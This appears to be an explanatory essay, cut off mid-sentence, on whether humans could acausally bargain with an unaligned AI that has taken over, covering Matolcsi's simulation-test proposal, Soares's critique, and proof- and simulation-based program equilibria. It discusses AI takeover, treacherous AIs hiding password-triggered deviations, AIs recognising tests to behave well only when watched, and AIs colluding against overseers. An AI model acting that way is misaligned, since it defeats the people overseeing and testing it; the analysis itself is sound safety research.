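# Must humans predict a particular unaligned AI in order to bargain with it acausally?

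## The proposed bargain and who would take part in it

An acausal bargain is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each acts on what it expects the other would do. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Since 2007, several writers have tried to use it to reduce the danger from unaligned AI. An unaligned AI, in this sense, is one that is powerful enough to take control of its world and has goals its makers did not want. It might kill everyone just because it had other uses for the Earth.

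The proposal starts from the possibility that humans might succeed in aligning AI, that is, in giving it the goals they meant to give it. With help from aligned superintelligent AI, the humans of that world would form a surviving civilization that controlled a large part of the universe. It would have enough resources to reward AIs that spare the humans in their power. An unaligned AI in a world where alignment had failed might foresee this and spare the humans in its own world.

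The two worlds might be branches of a single history, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, or distant regions of a very large universe. In either case, no message or payment passes between them, so it isn't obvious how they could trade.

### How a bargain can work without contact

In one thought experiment, two copies of the same computer program are in separate rooms. Each can press a button that costs it one dollar and gives the other copy ten. If both press, each gains nine dollars, and if neither presses, neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma because, whatever the other copy does, pressing leaves a copy one dollar poorer than not pressing. But the copies run the same program on the same inputs, so either both will press or neither will.

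Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose an act by what it would cause. A CDT agent keeps its dollar. In a version of this case in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper that argues for an alternative, the agent reasons that its action will not affect its twin's. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Pressing means that the other copy is pressing too, which is excellent news, so an EDT agent presses.

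An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) acts on the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a variant of Newcomb's problem that shows how UDT differs from EDT. A reliable predictor has set out two transparent boxes. One holds a small sum. The other holds a million dollars if and only if the predictor expected you, on seeing the million, to take that box alone. Suppose you see the million. Under EDT you take both boxes, because your choice no longer gives you any evidence about what they contain, but agents who reason like this tend to find the second box empty. Under UDT you take only the million, because agents with that policy tend to find it there. An AI that has just won control of a world is in a position similar to yours when you see the million.

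Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views that includes UDT and the functional decision theory of the 2017 paper. On these views, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The same procedure runs in both rooms, so an LDT agent presses.

A human civilization and an unaligned AI are nothing like copies of each other, but prediction can take the place of resemblance, as it does with the boxes. If one party will help only when it has good grounds to think the other would help in return, then the other's willingness to help affects what that other party gets, even though the two never interact.

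### Matolcsi's proposal

The most concrete version of the bargain with unaligned AIs comes from Dávid Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a post on the forum LessWrong that answers a sceptical essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Matolcsi supposes that humanity has aligned a superintelligence and spread through much of the universe. It then spends a small fraction of its resources as follows:

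1. It runs a large number of simulations of societies on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulations have to convince only a young AI, just smart enough to take over its world, that has not yet built far more intelligent successors. If computer simulations turn out not to be good enough, the civilization can set aside physical planets, let life evolve there and build AI, and keep watch with tiny robots.
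2. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the civilization observes what it does. The AI passes if it stops anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leaves the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them, and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. The AI has to make this change before it becomes smart or well-informed enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it starts running tests to find out, it fails.
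4. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes so long as it tortures no one. An AI that fails can expect at best a server to run on.

Without the timing rule, an AI could wait until it knew whether it was in a simulation, and then behave well only if it was.

Matolcsi also sketches how the reward would vary with the AI's behavior. He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed on its way to power, but would still give it two if it permanently left some human population alive and free. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not mind.

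Suppose that alignment fails in the real world and an AI takes over. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the standard example of a goal with no place for humans. It has read the human literature on simulations, including Matolcsi's post, and cannot tell whether its world is real, so it assigns probability *p* to being in one of these simulations. If it spares the humans, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*. It expects a net gain from sparing them whenever 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9 percent).

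Matolcsi expects *p* to be much higher than that. If even one successful civilization carries out the plan, there will be more young AIs inside simulations than outside them. (Simple counting may not work in an infinite universe, so people instead use measure, the weight given to each world when adding up outcomes across many worlds.) If successful alignment were rare, the civilizations that managed it could run more simulations or offer the AI a larger reward in each. As the real AI expanded into space, it would grow more confident that its world was real, since few simulators would bother to build one so large. By then, though, it would already have changed its code, so the humans would stay safe.

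AIs with smaller ambitions should be easier to persuade. One that wants only to survive, or to finish some large but limited task, loses almost nothing by giving up a planet and has a strong reason not to fail a test.

Matolcsi thinks this is basically the same thing as acausal trade, even though it looks like an ordinary incentive in disguise. The AI that spares the real Earth gets nothing for it, since the ten planets go to a simulated AI with the same goals, in a world where humans won. The civilization that hands them over gets nothing back from that AI either, because the people it wants to save live in a world it will never see. Each side gives up something at home to get something it values in the other's world. Matolcsi likes the trade framing because it shows that for every Earth saved, humans somewhere give up planets that they could have filled with good lives. The deal appeals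 to people who would happily forgo a few planets out of billions to save everyone on Earth, but a total utilitarian, who counts the good on every planet equally, should turn it down.

If this is trade, the number of simulations should not matter much. In the discussion under the post, Matolcsi grants that for an AI that maximizes expected value, a million simulations that each give it ten planets are equivalent to one that gives it ten million. He would still run the million, because the first AI to take over might reason more like a CDT agent. Such an agent has no interest in trading with worlds it cannot affect, but it can still consider that it might be in a simulation, where sparing the humans would cause the reward.

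### From Nelson's promise to anthropic capture

Matolcsi does not claim that the idea is original, and the earliest version he knows of is a message that Rolf Nelson sent to the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Nelson imagined that the year 2040 would bring either a friendly AI or a rogue AI that wanted to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places and was ready to turn the Earth into a computer to do it. He promised that if the friendly AI came, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations, and run the copy until it had to decide whether to destroy mankind. He would shut the copy down if it chose to do so and let it finish its calculation if it did not. Alexey Turchin (2021) explains in *Message to Any Future AI* that the promise was intended to make any rogue AI unsure whether it was the original or the copy, so that it would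 spare mankind.

The idea has a forerunner that involves no AI. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), an entry on a blog devoted to Nelson's problem, points to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In it, Elga asked whether Dr. Evil should be deterred by the thought that he may be a duplicate who could be punished. Elga concluded that he should, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Another entry on the blog proposes an "Open Promise", under which humans would commit to whichever promise a later superintelligence judged to have been the best one to make, as long as keeping it took no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources.

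Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the idea anthropic capture. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a method of control in which an advanced AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways that its simulators will reward. Bostrom discusses it only in a boxed passage of about two pages, and he expected it to work mainly on AIs with modest goals, such as one content with forty-five virtual paperclips. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would probably act as though its world were real, because its choices could make the most difference in that case.

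Matolcsi's terms partly address this difficulty by letting the AI keep the rest of the universe. Bostrom asked whether an AI would give up taking over the world, and no reward from a simulator is likely to match that for an unlimited maximizer. Under Matolcsi's terms, the AI only has to weigh ten planets against one, which even a paperclip maximizer can find attractive. He also drops most of the threat in Nelson's version, partly on moral grounds and partly because a clever AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats, so an AI that fails his test still gets its server.

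### What the AI would give up

One planet is probably too little to offer the AI, because working around humans would delay its spread into space, a problem Matolcsi himself raises. An AI in a hurry would want to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. The longer the AI waits, the more galaxies the expansion of the universe carries out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of everything reachable. If alien civilizations are also claiming space, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million per year.

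He doubts that sparing the humans would delay an AI by more than a year, and he would offer up to about one part in ten million of all resources to compensate for the delay. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who largely agreed with the post, suggested a similar amount, between one part in a billion and one part in ten million. On Ord's figures, one part in ten million is about 1,500 galaxies, so the ten planets are best read as a placeholder.

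Even so, a surviving civilization could spare the resources. Matolcsi imagines it dividing the universe equally among the eight billion people now alive, so that 80 people's shares would together make up one part in a hundred million. He accepts that the AI's share would have to be larger than this, because alignment may well be more likely to fail than to succeed and the AI would want a margin in its favor.

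These figures apply to an AI that has already taken over. Greenblatt later added that the AI would have to give up much more than one part in ten million if the aim were to change how it takes over, or if it faced strong competition from other AIs and could not risk a delay. Matolcsi similarly concedes that an AI that could improve its chances of gaining the universe by using weapons of mass destruction would not hold back for the sake of a few planets. At best, then, the bargain protects the people who are still alive when the takeover ends.

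### Who promises and who pays

Humans alive today cannot fulfill the human side of the bargain. They have no planets to give away, and Matolcsi agrees with Soares that they could not build a simulation good enough to fool an AI capable of taking over the world. They can still make a promise and hope that a future AI treats it as evidence of what civilizations like theirs do when they succeed. Matolcsi gives this as his main reason for writing the post, though others in the discussion doubted that anything said now could bind humans in the far future.

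The surviving civilization would predict the unaligned AI's choices and carry out its own side of the bargain, with superintelligent help and enormous computing power. Present humans would not have to make these predictions. The objection that no human could foresee a superintelligence's choices is therefore a reason to reject the scheme only if the surviving civilization could not foresee them either.

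The AI that decides whether to spare the real Earth is in one world, and the AI that the survivors watch and reward is in another, so the bargain depends on some connection between how the two choose. Turchin lists, as one weak point of Nelson's promise, that a rogue AI may not believe the friendly AI could model it. Soares argues more specifically that an unaligned AI might have any of a great many goals, and that the survivors would struggle to work out which AI had killed their counterparts. Even with all the planets they needed, they might not know which AI to reward, or for what. This raises the question of whether the survivors must know which AI they are dealing with.

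## Why a reward must depend on what the AI chooses

A reward gives an AI a reason to spare humans only if killing them would make it less likely to get the reward. A civilization that rewarded every AI it could think of, including those that killed humans, would give none of them a reason to spare humans. Much of Nate Soares's 2022 essay against acausal bargains relies on this requirement. He argued that humans can't meet it because they can't tell what a particular AI would do.

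### The AI in the box

Suppose you have locked a paperclip maximizer in a box and hold the only key. If it stays there, it gets no paperclips. If you let it out, it can take over the whole reachable universe. You offer to open the box in return for half of that universe. Soares expects that in practice the AI would trick you into opening the box for nothing, or that some bureaucracy would open it because a competitor was catching up. He assumes both problems away and argues as follows:

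1. You have to move first. The AI decides whether to pay only after it has spread through space and become far more intelligent, when you can no longer make it do anything.
2. The AI cares only about paperclips. It will pay only if AIs that pay end up with more paperclips than AIs that cheat.
3. Paying costs it half the universe. To come out ahead, an AI that pays must have had a better chance of getting out of the box.
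4. You can't see what it will do. You look through the code, understand some of it, and put the chance that it will pay at 50 percent. On average that is worth a quarter of the universe to you, which sounds better than anything you would get from the next AI that somebody builds, so you open the box.
5. You would have opened it for a treacherous AI too, because a treacherous AI would have looked the same to you.
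6. An AI that pays therefore gets out no more often than one that cheats, and it ends up with half as many paperclips. So the AI cheats.

Your guess of 50 percent may be accurate, since perhaps half of all the AIs that look like this one would keep their promises. But it is a guess about the whole group, and the AI in the box can't improve it by being honest. Soares asks us to hold the AI's code fixed and consider whether you could tell what that code would lead it to do. He grants that people who inspected many AIs would probably approve aligned ones more often than unaligned ones. That doesn't help here, because intending to keep a promise doesn't make an unaligned AI look aligned.

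Soares assumes that the AI follows LDT, which favors his opponents' case. The AI is already out of the box when it has to honor the bargain, so a CDT agent would keep everything. An EDT agent would too, because honoring the bargain would no longer be evidence about whether you opened the box. Only an agent that considers how its policy affected your decision has any reason to honor the bargain, and Soares argues that even this agent will find that its policy had no effect.

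An honest AI would want humans to be able to read its mind, but a treacherous one would want even more to look readable while hiding something. In Soares's example, the AI adds an obscure part to its own mind that makes it cooperate only with those who understand it well enough to find the password "potato". Alien superintelligences would find the password, so the AI could deal honestly with them while cheating the humans, who wouldn't find it. Soares suspects that anyone able to rule out such tricks would know enough about minds to build an aligned AI, and so wouldn't need the bargain.

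This last argument does not apply to a surviving civilization, which has already built an aligned AI and wants the bargain in order to help people in other worlds. Superintelligent help would also make the survivors much better judges than you are. Most of Soares's steps carry over to their case if we replace opening the box with giving the reward, though the fourth is doubtful.

### Cooperating with a rock

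Soares argues that LDT agents cooperate when it gets them more of what they want, not because they are nice to one another or to everybody. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an LDT agent defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does. The agent cooperates with its copy in the next room only because the copy's choice matches its own. If you would open the box whatever the AI intended, an LDT AI would defect against you for the same reason it defects against the rock.

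Newcomb's problem works the same way. Soares describes a being who puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another, without trying to predict anything, and offers an agent either or both. An LDT agent takes both. It would leave the thousand behind only if the being had predicted the agent's choice and used that prediction to decide whether to fill the larger box. Soares notes that, with these sums, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05 percent of the time for leaving the thousand behind to be worthwhile.

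As an exception to the rule about rocks, an LDT agent will cooperate with a rock if enough other agents base their treatment of the agent on how it treats rocks. For example, if 10 percent of its opponents are rocks and the other 90 percent cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock, it does better by cooperating with rocks. Soares doubts that such opponents are common, or that they could offer an AI enough to make up for losing half a universe.

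But the proposed bargain has the same structure. The humans in the AI's power correspond to the rocks, since they have lost control and can't respond to anything the AI decides. The survivors correspond to the other opponents, who treat the AI according to how it treats the humans in its power. They are asking it to give up a planet and perhaps accept some delay, which is far less than half a universe.

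### The condition in symbols

Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, as a paperclip maximizer would. To spare its humans, it must give up an amount *c*. The survivors offer it a reward *R*. Let *w* be the measure of the worlds where they could deliver the reward, relative to the measure of worlds like the AI's own. They deliver it with probability *t* if the AI would spare its humans, and *f* if it would not.

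If the AI spares the humans, it can expect *wRt* − *c*. If it kills them, it can expect *wRf*. Sparing them is worthwhile only if

*wR*(*t* − *f*) > *c*.

With Matolcsi's placeholder figures, *R* is ten planets and *c* is one. If *w* is also 1, meaning that worlds where humans give the reward have as much measure as worlds like the AI's own, the gap between *t* and *f* must exceed 0.1. The table shows what would result from some ways of giving the reward.

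| What the survivors do | *t* | *f* | *wR*(*t* − *f*) | Is it worth a planet to spare the humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward every AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Toss a coin for each AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Judge a little better than chance | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Judge perfectly | 1 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

When *t* equals *f*, no reward is large enough, because any reward multiplied by a gap of zero is zero. Otherwise, the larger the reward, the smaller the gap can be. If the survivors offered a thousand planets instead of ten, a gap of just over 0.001 would be enough. So for Soares's objection to succeed, humans would have to be not just bad at predicting the AI, but no better than someone who knew nothing about what it would do.

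Two earlier results are special cases of this inequality. Matolcsi's threshold, which requires the AI to assign a probability above 1/11 to being in a simulation, assumes a perfect judge (*t* = 1 and *f* = 0), with *w* equal to *p*/(1 − *p*). Newcomb's problem has a reward of a million and a cost of a thousand, so the gap must be more than 0.001, which means the predictor must be right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

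If the survivors feel sorry for AIs that fail the test and give them nearly as much as those that pass, they reduce the incentive just as they would by judging badly. *R* is the difference between the two prizes, which is why the AIs that fail Matolcsi's test get a server and not a planet. The same is true of threats. As Soares points out, an AI has no reason to give in to someone who would punish it either way.

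The more you ask for, the more your chance of releasing an honest AI must exceed your chance of releasing a treacherous one. In the box example, an honest AI gives you half the universe if it gets out, so honesty is worthwhile for it only if you are more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. If you asked for a millionth of the universe, you would only have to be about one part in a million more likely to release the honest one. This may be why people who agree about the logic disagree about the conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Soares that decision theory won't get humans a large share of the universe, but thought Soares hadn't shown that they wouldn't get a tiny one, between a millionth and a trillionth.

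Soares also considers a version with simulations, in which humans promise to run many copies of the AI later and reward those that behaved well. In his example, the AI would give up half the universe in return for 1 percent of it. The AI refuses because it would end up with 51 percent of the universe for paperclips instead of all of it. It would refuse even if the humans could read its mind perfectly, because what it gives up, *c*, is fifty times the reward, *R*. Under Matolcsi's terms, *R* is larger than *c*.

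Soares has a better argument for why the AI wouldn't give you even a small share, such as a star system, on the slight chance that you had been able to tell what it would do. He puts a star system at about one part in a trillion trillion of the reachable universe, but argues that a superintelligence could become confident enough that you hadn't been able to tell. It would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, which it could get by studying how you had inspected its code or by scanning your brain. This is plausible if the AI can examine you. But the survivors are in another world, where it can't watch them, so it would have to rely on a general estimate of how well such civilizations judge AIs. It would be odd for that estimate to put their chance of judging correctly below about one in a trillion trillion.

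The bargain can also fail because *w* is too small. This is a serious worry, but better prediction wouldn't fix it. With a reward of ten planets and *w* below 0.1, even perfect judges couldn't offer enough. Soares suspects that *w* may be too small in our case, since the outcome on Earth may already be close to settled. If it would take 75 even-odds quantum coincidences to turn a losing world into a winning one, the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the losers, even by trading everything they own.

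### What Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about

The discussion under Soares's essay returned to an argument that Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky started about fifteen years ago. Dai first proposed UDT, and Yudkowsky helped Soares edit the essay and wrote a few of its paragraphs. Their argument began with Dai's puzzle about why intelligence might be a disadvantage.

In the puzzle, people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 10. A random-number generator chooses half of the rounds to become public. Anyone who defects gains a point immediately but runs a 50 percent risk of being found out and losing 2 points in every later round, so everyone cooperates. Now suppose that a few smart players can predict which rounds will become public, and that everybody knows who they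 are. The others expect them to defect in the private rounds. Someone who cooperates with a smart player would then gain 2 points half of the time and lose 10 the other half, an average loss of 4. Nobody cooperates with the smart players as a result, so their ability to predict leaves them worse off.

Yudkowsky replied that truly smart players would foresee this and make it their policy to cooperate in private rounds as well. The others would predict this, and everyone would be better off. Dai answered that the others could predict it only if they could simulate the smart players. If they couldn't, their choice would be logically independent of what the smart players did (*t* would equal *f* in the notation above), and the smart players should defect. Yudkowsky accepted something close to this at the time. He warned that people who got an LDT-style agent's reasoning wrong would suffer for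 it, because their action would not really depend on that agent's decision.

In a comment on Soares's essay, Dai argued that Yudkowsky's old position had encouraged the belief Soares was attacking. If humans could cooperate with an LDT agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, then people who couldn't solve alignment should apparently build an unaligned superintelligence anyway and expect it to treat them well in return. Another participant objected that this would follow only if humans decided whether to build the AI based on how it would treat them. At present they would build it regardless, like the rock. To base the decision on their treatment, they would have to predict whether a future AI would reward them, which might be harder than aligning it.

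Dai didn't dispute that assessment of humans, but he objected to the participant's claim that the situation was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. In the original dilemma, neither prisoner can see what the other does. Dai credited Yudkowsky with suggesting that they could still respond to each other's choices through simulation or logical inference, but thought Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about how well people could do this. Yudkowsky said that by a "dumb player" he had meant one who couldn't predict the random numbers but could simulate the other players faithfully, and that he hadn't realized they were talking about humans. Dai then quoted an old comment in which he himself was the player with the faulty simulation.

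So the two mostly disagreed about what each had meant. Neither claimed that present-day humans could make their choice depend on a superintelligence's, and both assumed that cooperation requires such dependence. The other participant added that a prisoner's dilemma is pointless if you know nothing about your opponent, and doubted that anyone could have a winning strategy against a mind picked completely at random. The survivors would know something about their opponent, since the AI they want to influence came out of a human civilization much like their own.

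### Reading the other party's program

Game theorists have studied an extreme case, in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) traces this version of the prisoner's dilemma to work by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and get 2 points each. If one player submits any other program instead, the remaining copy defects and that player gets at most 1 point, so the two copies are a program equilibrium.

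This program cooperates only if it can see the other program's source code and that code exactly matches its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) points out that two such programs would defect against each other if they differed only in how they encoded their source code. The paper replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it can't.

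Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. They use a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The statement here is that both FairBots cooperate. If it is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and the statement will be true. The system can prove this from the way the programs work. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate, so each finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

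The two FairBots can still cooperate if they use different programming languages, or even different systems of logic, as long as the systems have enough in common. If its logic proves only true things, a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. The original version searches through proofs of any length, which no real machine could do, but two FairBots still cooperate if each search is limited to a large enough number of steps.

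Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with the rock, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that always cooperates. To show that this isn't callous, they give the example of someone with a cold who is wondering whether to go out and infect people. The virus has so far "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but no one would feel obliged to return the favor by spreading it. They add that if the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, the host might well negotiate with it.

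They also describe JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with FairBot, regardless of how the opponent treats JustBot itself. They don't expect such a program to arise naturally, because it rewards others for their behavior toward a third party. The survivors would do the same, but they would have a good reason, since the third party is the people they want to save.

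Proof-based cooperation requires detailed knowledge of one particular agent, because each program needs the other's code. No one has to know in advance which agent that will be, since the same FairBot can deal with any program it can prove things about. Barasz and colleagues warn that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and that people's ability to read one another resembles it only very slightly. A surviving civilization might be able to prove a great deal about a program whose code it had, but the AI it wants to influence is in another world and can't send its code.

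*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), studies what happens when a player gets only some information about the other. They want to know how much AIs can learn about one another before they start to collude against their overseers. In their model, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The belief depends on which program the opponent really is but may not identify it.

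They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it could replace any program it might submit with one that acts differently but looks identical to the other player. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the game has the same stable outcomes as it would if neither could see the other's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, both defect. Soares's treacherous AI with its hidden password uses an undetectable deviation. The bargain would fail even if only the AI had them, because the survivors' reward to the AI could not then depend on what it did, and it would have no reason to give up anything to spare people.

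This is a strict condition, and an AI fails to meet it if some change in its behavior would alter what the other side sees. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when they let higher-scoring programs become more common. So partial information can be enough if it has some bearing on what the AI will do, but information about other matters doesn't help, however much of it there is.

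### Running the other party

The survivors might not need to understand the AI's code if they could run it and see what it does. But two programs that each ran the other would never finish, because each run would contain another run. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that avoids this by sometimes choosing its move without running its opponent. In a simple version for the prisoner's dilemma, the program cooperates automatically with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it runs its opponent against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, the chain of runs ends after about 20 steps on average, and both always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates only 5 percent of the time. In the notation above, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0.05.

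Matolcsi's test is a one-sided version of this. The survivors simulate the AI, while the AI only forms an expectation about how they will treat AIs that pass, so no regress arises. The method also works on minds that nobody can interpret, which matters if the AI resembles today's neural networks. A hidden password would matter only if it affected how the AI behaved in the simulation.

But running an AI shows only what it does in the situations it is tested in. Duclaux and colleagues note that if testers can see only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, it can behave in any way on all other inputs without being caught. The tests deter an AI only if it can't distinguish them from real situations. An AI that could recognize the survivors' simulations would spare the humans there and kill them in the real world. Its copies would receive the ten planets whatever it did in the real world,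 so *t* and *f* would be equal again, even if the survivors observed every copy with perfect accuracy. To prevent this, Matolcsi requires the AI to commit itself before it can investigate whether it is in a simulation.

The survivors have to run a program that tends to choose as the real AI does. An exact copy would be ideal, but the inequality doesn't require one. Suppose the AI they run makes the same choice as the real one 60 percent of the time, whichever choice that is, and they give the reward based on the choice they see. Then *t* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, and the gap of 0.2 is twice what ten planets for one would require. The survivors don't have to know the real AI's name, history or goals, as long as they have some way of finding a program that is informative about it.

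### Correlation without a model

Cooperation might also be possible if no party examines another. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* begins with the claim that you should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against someone who reasons enough like you, because your cooperation makes theirs more likely. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. An older version of the argument compares the players to two good students who are bound to get the same answer to the same sum. Hal Finney made much the same point in 2002 about two parties who run the same deterministic calculation, and Dai agreed with him.

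Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain many civilizations that will never meet. Taking the values of agents elsewhere into account makes it more likely that similar reasoners among them will do the same for you. To know what would help them, you need only a rough idea of what such agents tend to want, not a simulation of any of them.

In the bargain, an unaligned AI and the survivors would each be deciding whether to give up a little for agents elsewhere whose goals they don't share. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the survivors will reward it if its own reasoning leads it to spare the humans, and a 45 percent chance if it doesn't. The 0.15 difference is enough to justify giving up one planet for a possible reward of ten when *w* is 1, even though neither side has a model of the other as an individual.

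Whether the AI sees such a gap depends on its decision theory. An EDT agent sees one if sparing the humans would be evidence that the survivors pay. Its choice can still be evidence of this because, unlike the AI that has already left its box, it will never find out whether they paid. An LDT agent sees a gap only if it regards its decision and the survivors' as outputs of the same procedure, or at least of related ones. A CDT agent sees none unless it suspects that it is in one of the survivors' simulations.

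It is also unclear how similar two reasoners have to be for their choices to be correlated. One commenter on Soares's essay suggested that the answer might vary between AIs, as goals do. Some AIs might see themselves as correlated with anyone who reasons even vaguely along LDT lines, and others only with near-perfect copies of themselves, and neither kind would find its view mistaken on reflection. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, "to say the least", that similar mental abilities are enough for superrationality. Dai's best guess is that there is very little logical correlation even between two humans.

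There is even less reason to expect a correlation between the decisions of an unaligned AI and those of a human civilization. The survivors might well reward AIs out of pity for the people in worlds where alignment failed, rather than because of a general argument about cooperating across the multiverse. A paperclip maximizer feels no pity, so its decision would be poor evidence about theirs. If the survivors gave the reward out of sympathy regardless of what AIs do, an AI could kill its humans and expect the same reward.

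## Dealing with the whole range of possible AIs

To reward an AI for sparing its humans, the survivors in another world have to know what it wants as well as what it would do. A paperclip maximizer won't give up a planet in exchange for gold obelisks in another world. Soares raised this half of the objection in a remark that Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Soares expects something like 1 percent of worlds to have human survivors, 1 percent to be full of paperclips, 1 percent to be full of giant gold obelisks, and so on through a long list of goals, so the survivors would have to deal with many different AIs. Bargaining would be easier if paperclip maximizers took over the other 99 percent of worlds, because the survivors could then set aside some planets for paperclips.

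### A deal for every possible goal

The commenter quetzal_rainbow turned this into a calculation. Suppose it would take 100 bits to specify which unaligned AI humans had built. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs, or about 10³⁰. (The commenter wrote 10³³ by mistake.) If the survivors had to give each AI ten planets, they would need about 10³¹ planets. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ protons and the Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even if the survivors could turn every proton into an atom and build planets from them, they would have only about 10³⁰ planets.

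If humans used the whole universe for these deals, they could make 10²⁹ of them, enough to cover about 8 percent of the possible AIs. An AI that didn't know whether it was covered would expect 0.8 of a planet in return for giving up one, so it would kill its humans. The commenter mistakenly put the expected return at a thousandth of a planet. The corrected figure is much closer to breaking even, but ten more bits of variety among the possible AIs would bring it back below a thousandth.

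Soares considered a more modest arrangement, in which the survivors would use some stars to pursue a mixture of the goals that human-made AIs were likely to have. In exchange, the humans in many of the worlds where alignment had failed would each get an asteroid. He thought this looked dicey, and it seems to have the same problem, since splitting those stars 2¹⁰⁰ ways leaves almost nothing for each AI.

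### One draw for each surviving civilization

Matolcsi replied that no civilization has to make all 2¹⁰⁰ deals. Each civilization deals with a single AI, picked at random from the distribution of possible AIs. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he described this as spinning "a big quantum wheel". The choice depends on quantum events, so if the many-worlds interpretation is right, surviving civilizations in some branch pick each possible AI, whether it is a paperclip maximizer or an obelisk builder.

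The commenter's calculation is wrong because it accounts for the variety of AIs on only one side of the bargain. It compares one surviving civilization with 2¹⁰⁰ AIs that each give up a planet. But in each world where alignment failed, only one AI takes over and has a planet to give up. A particular AI might arise in only one of every 2¹⁰⁰ such worlds. If one of every 2¹⁰⁰ surviving civilizations randomly picks that AI to reward, the AI can expect as large a reward as it could if all unaligned AIs wanted the same thing.

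Matolcsi says that sampling seems easy to do by simulating how AIs come to exist. Combined with his test for simulated AIs, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The survivors set up a society much like ours shortly before it builds powerful AI. They let chance settle whatever history might have left open, such as which company takes the lead, what data it trains on, and the random numbers that start the training run.
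2. They let the society train its AI and put it to use.
3. If the AI turns out to be aligned, or never takes over, there is usually nobody to rescue, and they draw again.
4. If the AI takes over, they apply Matolcsi's test.
5. If it passes, they pay it in whatever it values.

The easiest way to do the last step is to give the AI ten planets and let it use them. A paperclip maximizer will make paperclips and an obelisk builder will make obelisks, so nobody has to work out beforehand which one it is. This is why Matolcsi says that Soares's objection "doesn't even type-check" against the version with simulations. The objection applies more naturally to survivors who try to predict from theory what AIs elsewhere would want, and then make it for them. Matolcsi thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that they would have to run some kind of simulation anyway, to learn which goals are common and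 which AIs spare their humans. Greenblatt points out that if they could predict AIs without simulating them, they would avoid the risk of creating sentient AIs.

The third step has an exception. Suppose an AI could scheme against the humans training it, but deliberately lets them change its goals until it is aligned. If the survivors rewarded only AIs that took over, they would be encouraging takeovers. Matolcsi would therefore save a copy of the AI from before its goals changed, revive it later, and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.

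Planets suit an AI that wants as much as possible of something. Some AIs might only want to survive or to finish a limited task, and Matolcsi offers them different terms, which the survivors could apply because they would have watched the AI long enough to see what it wanted:

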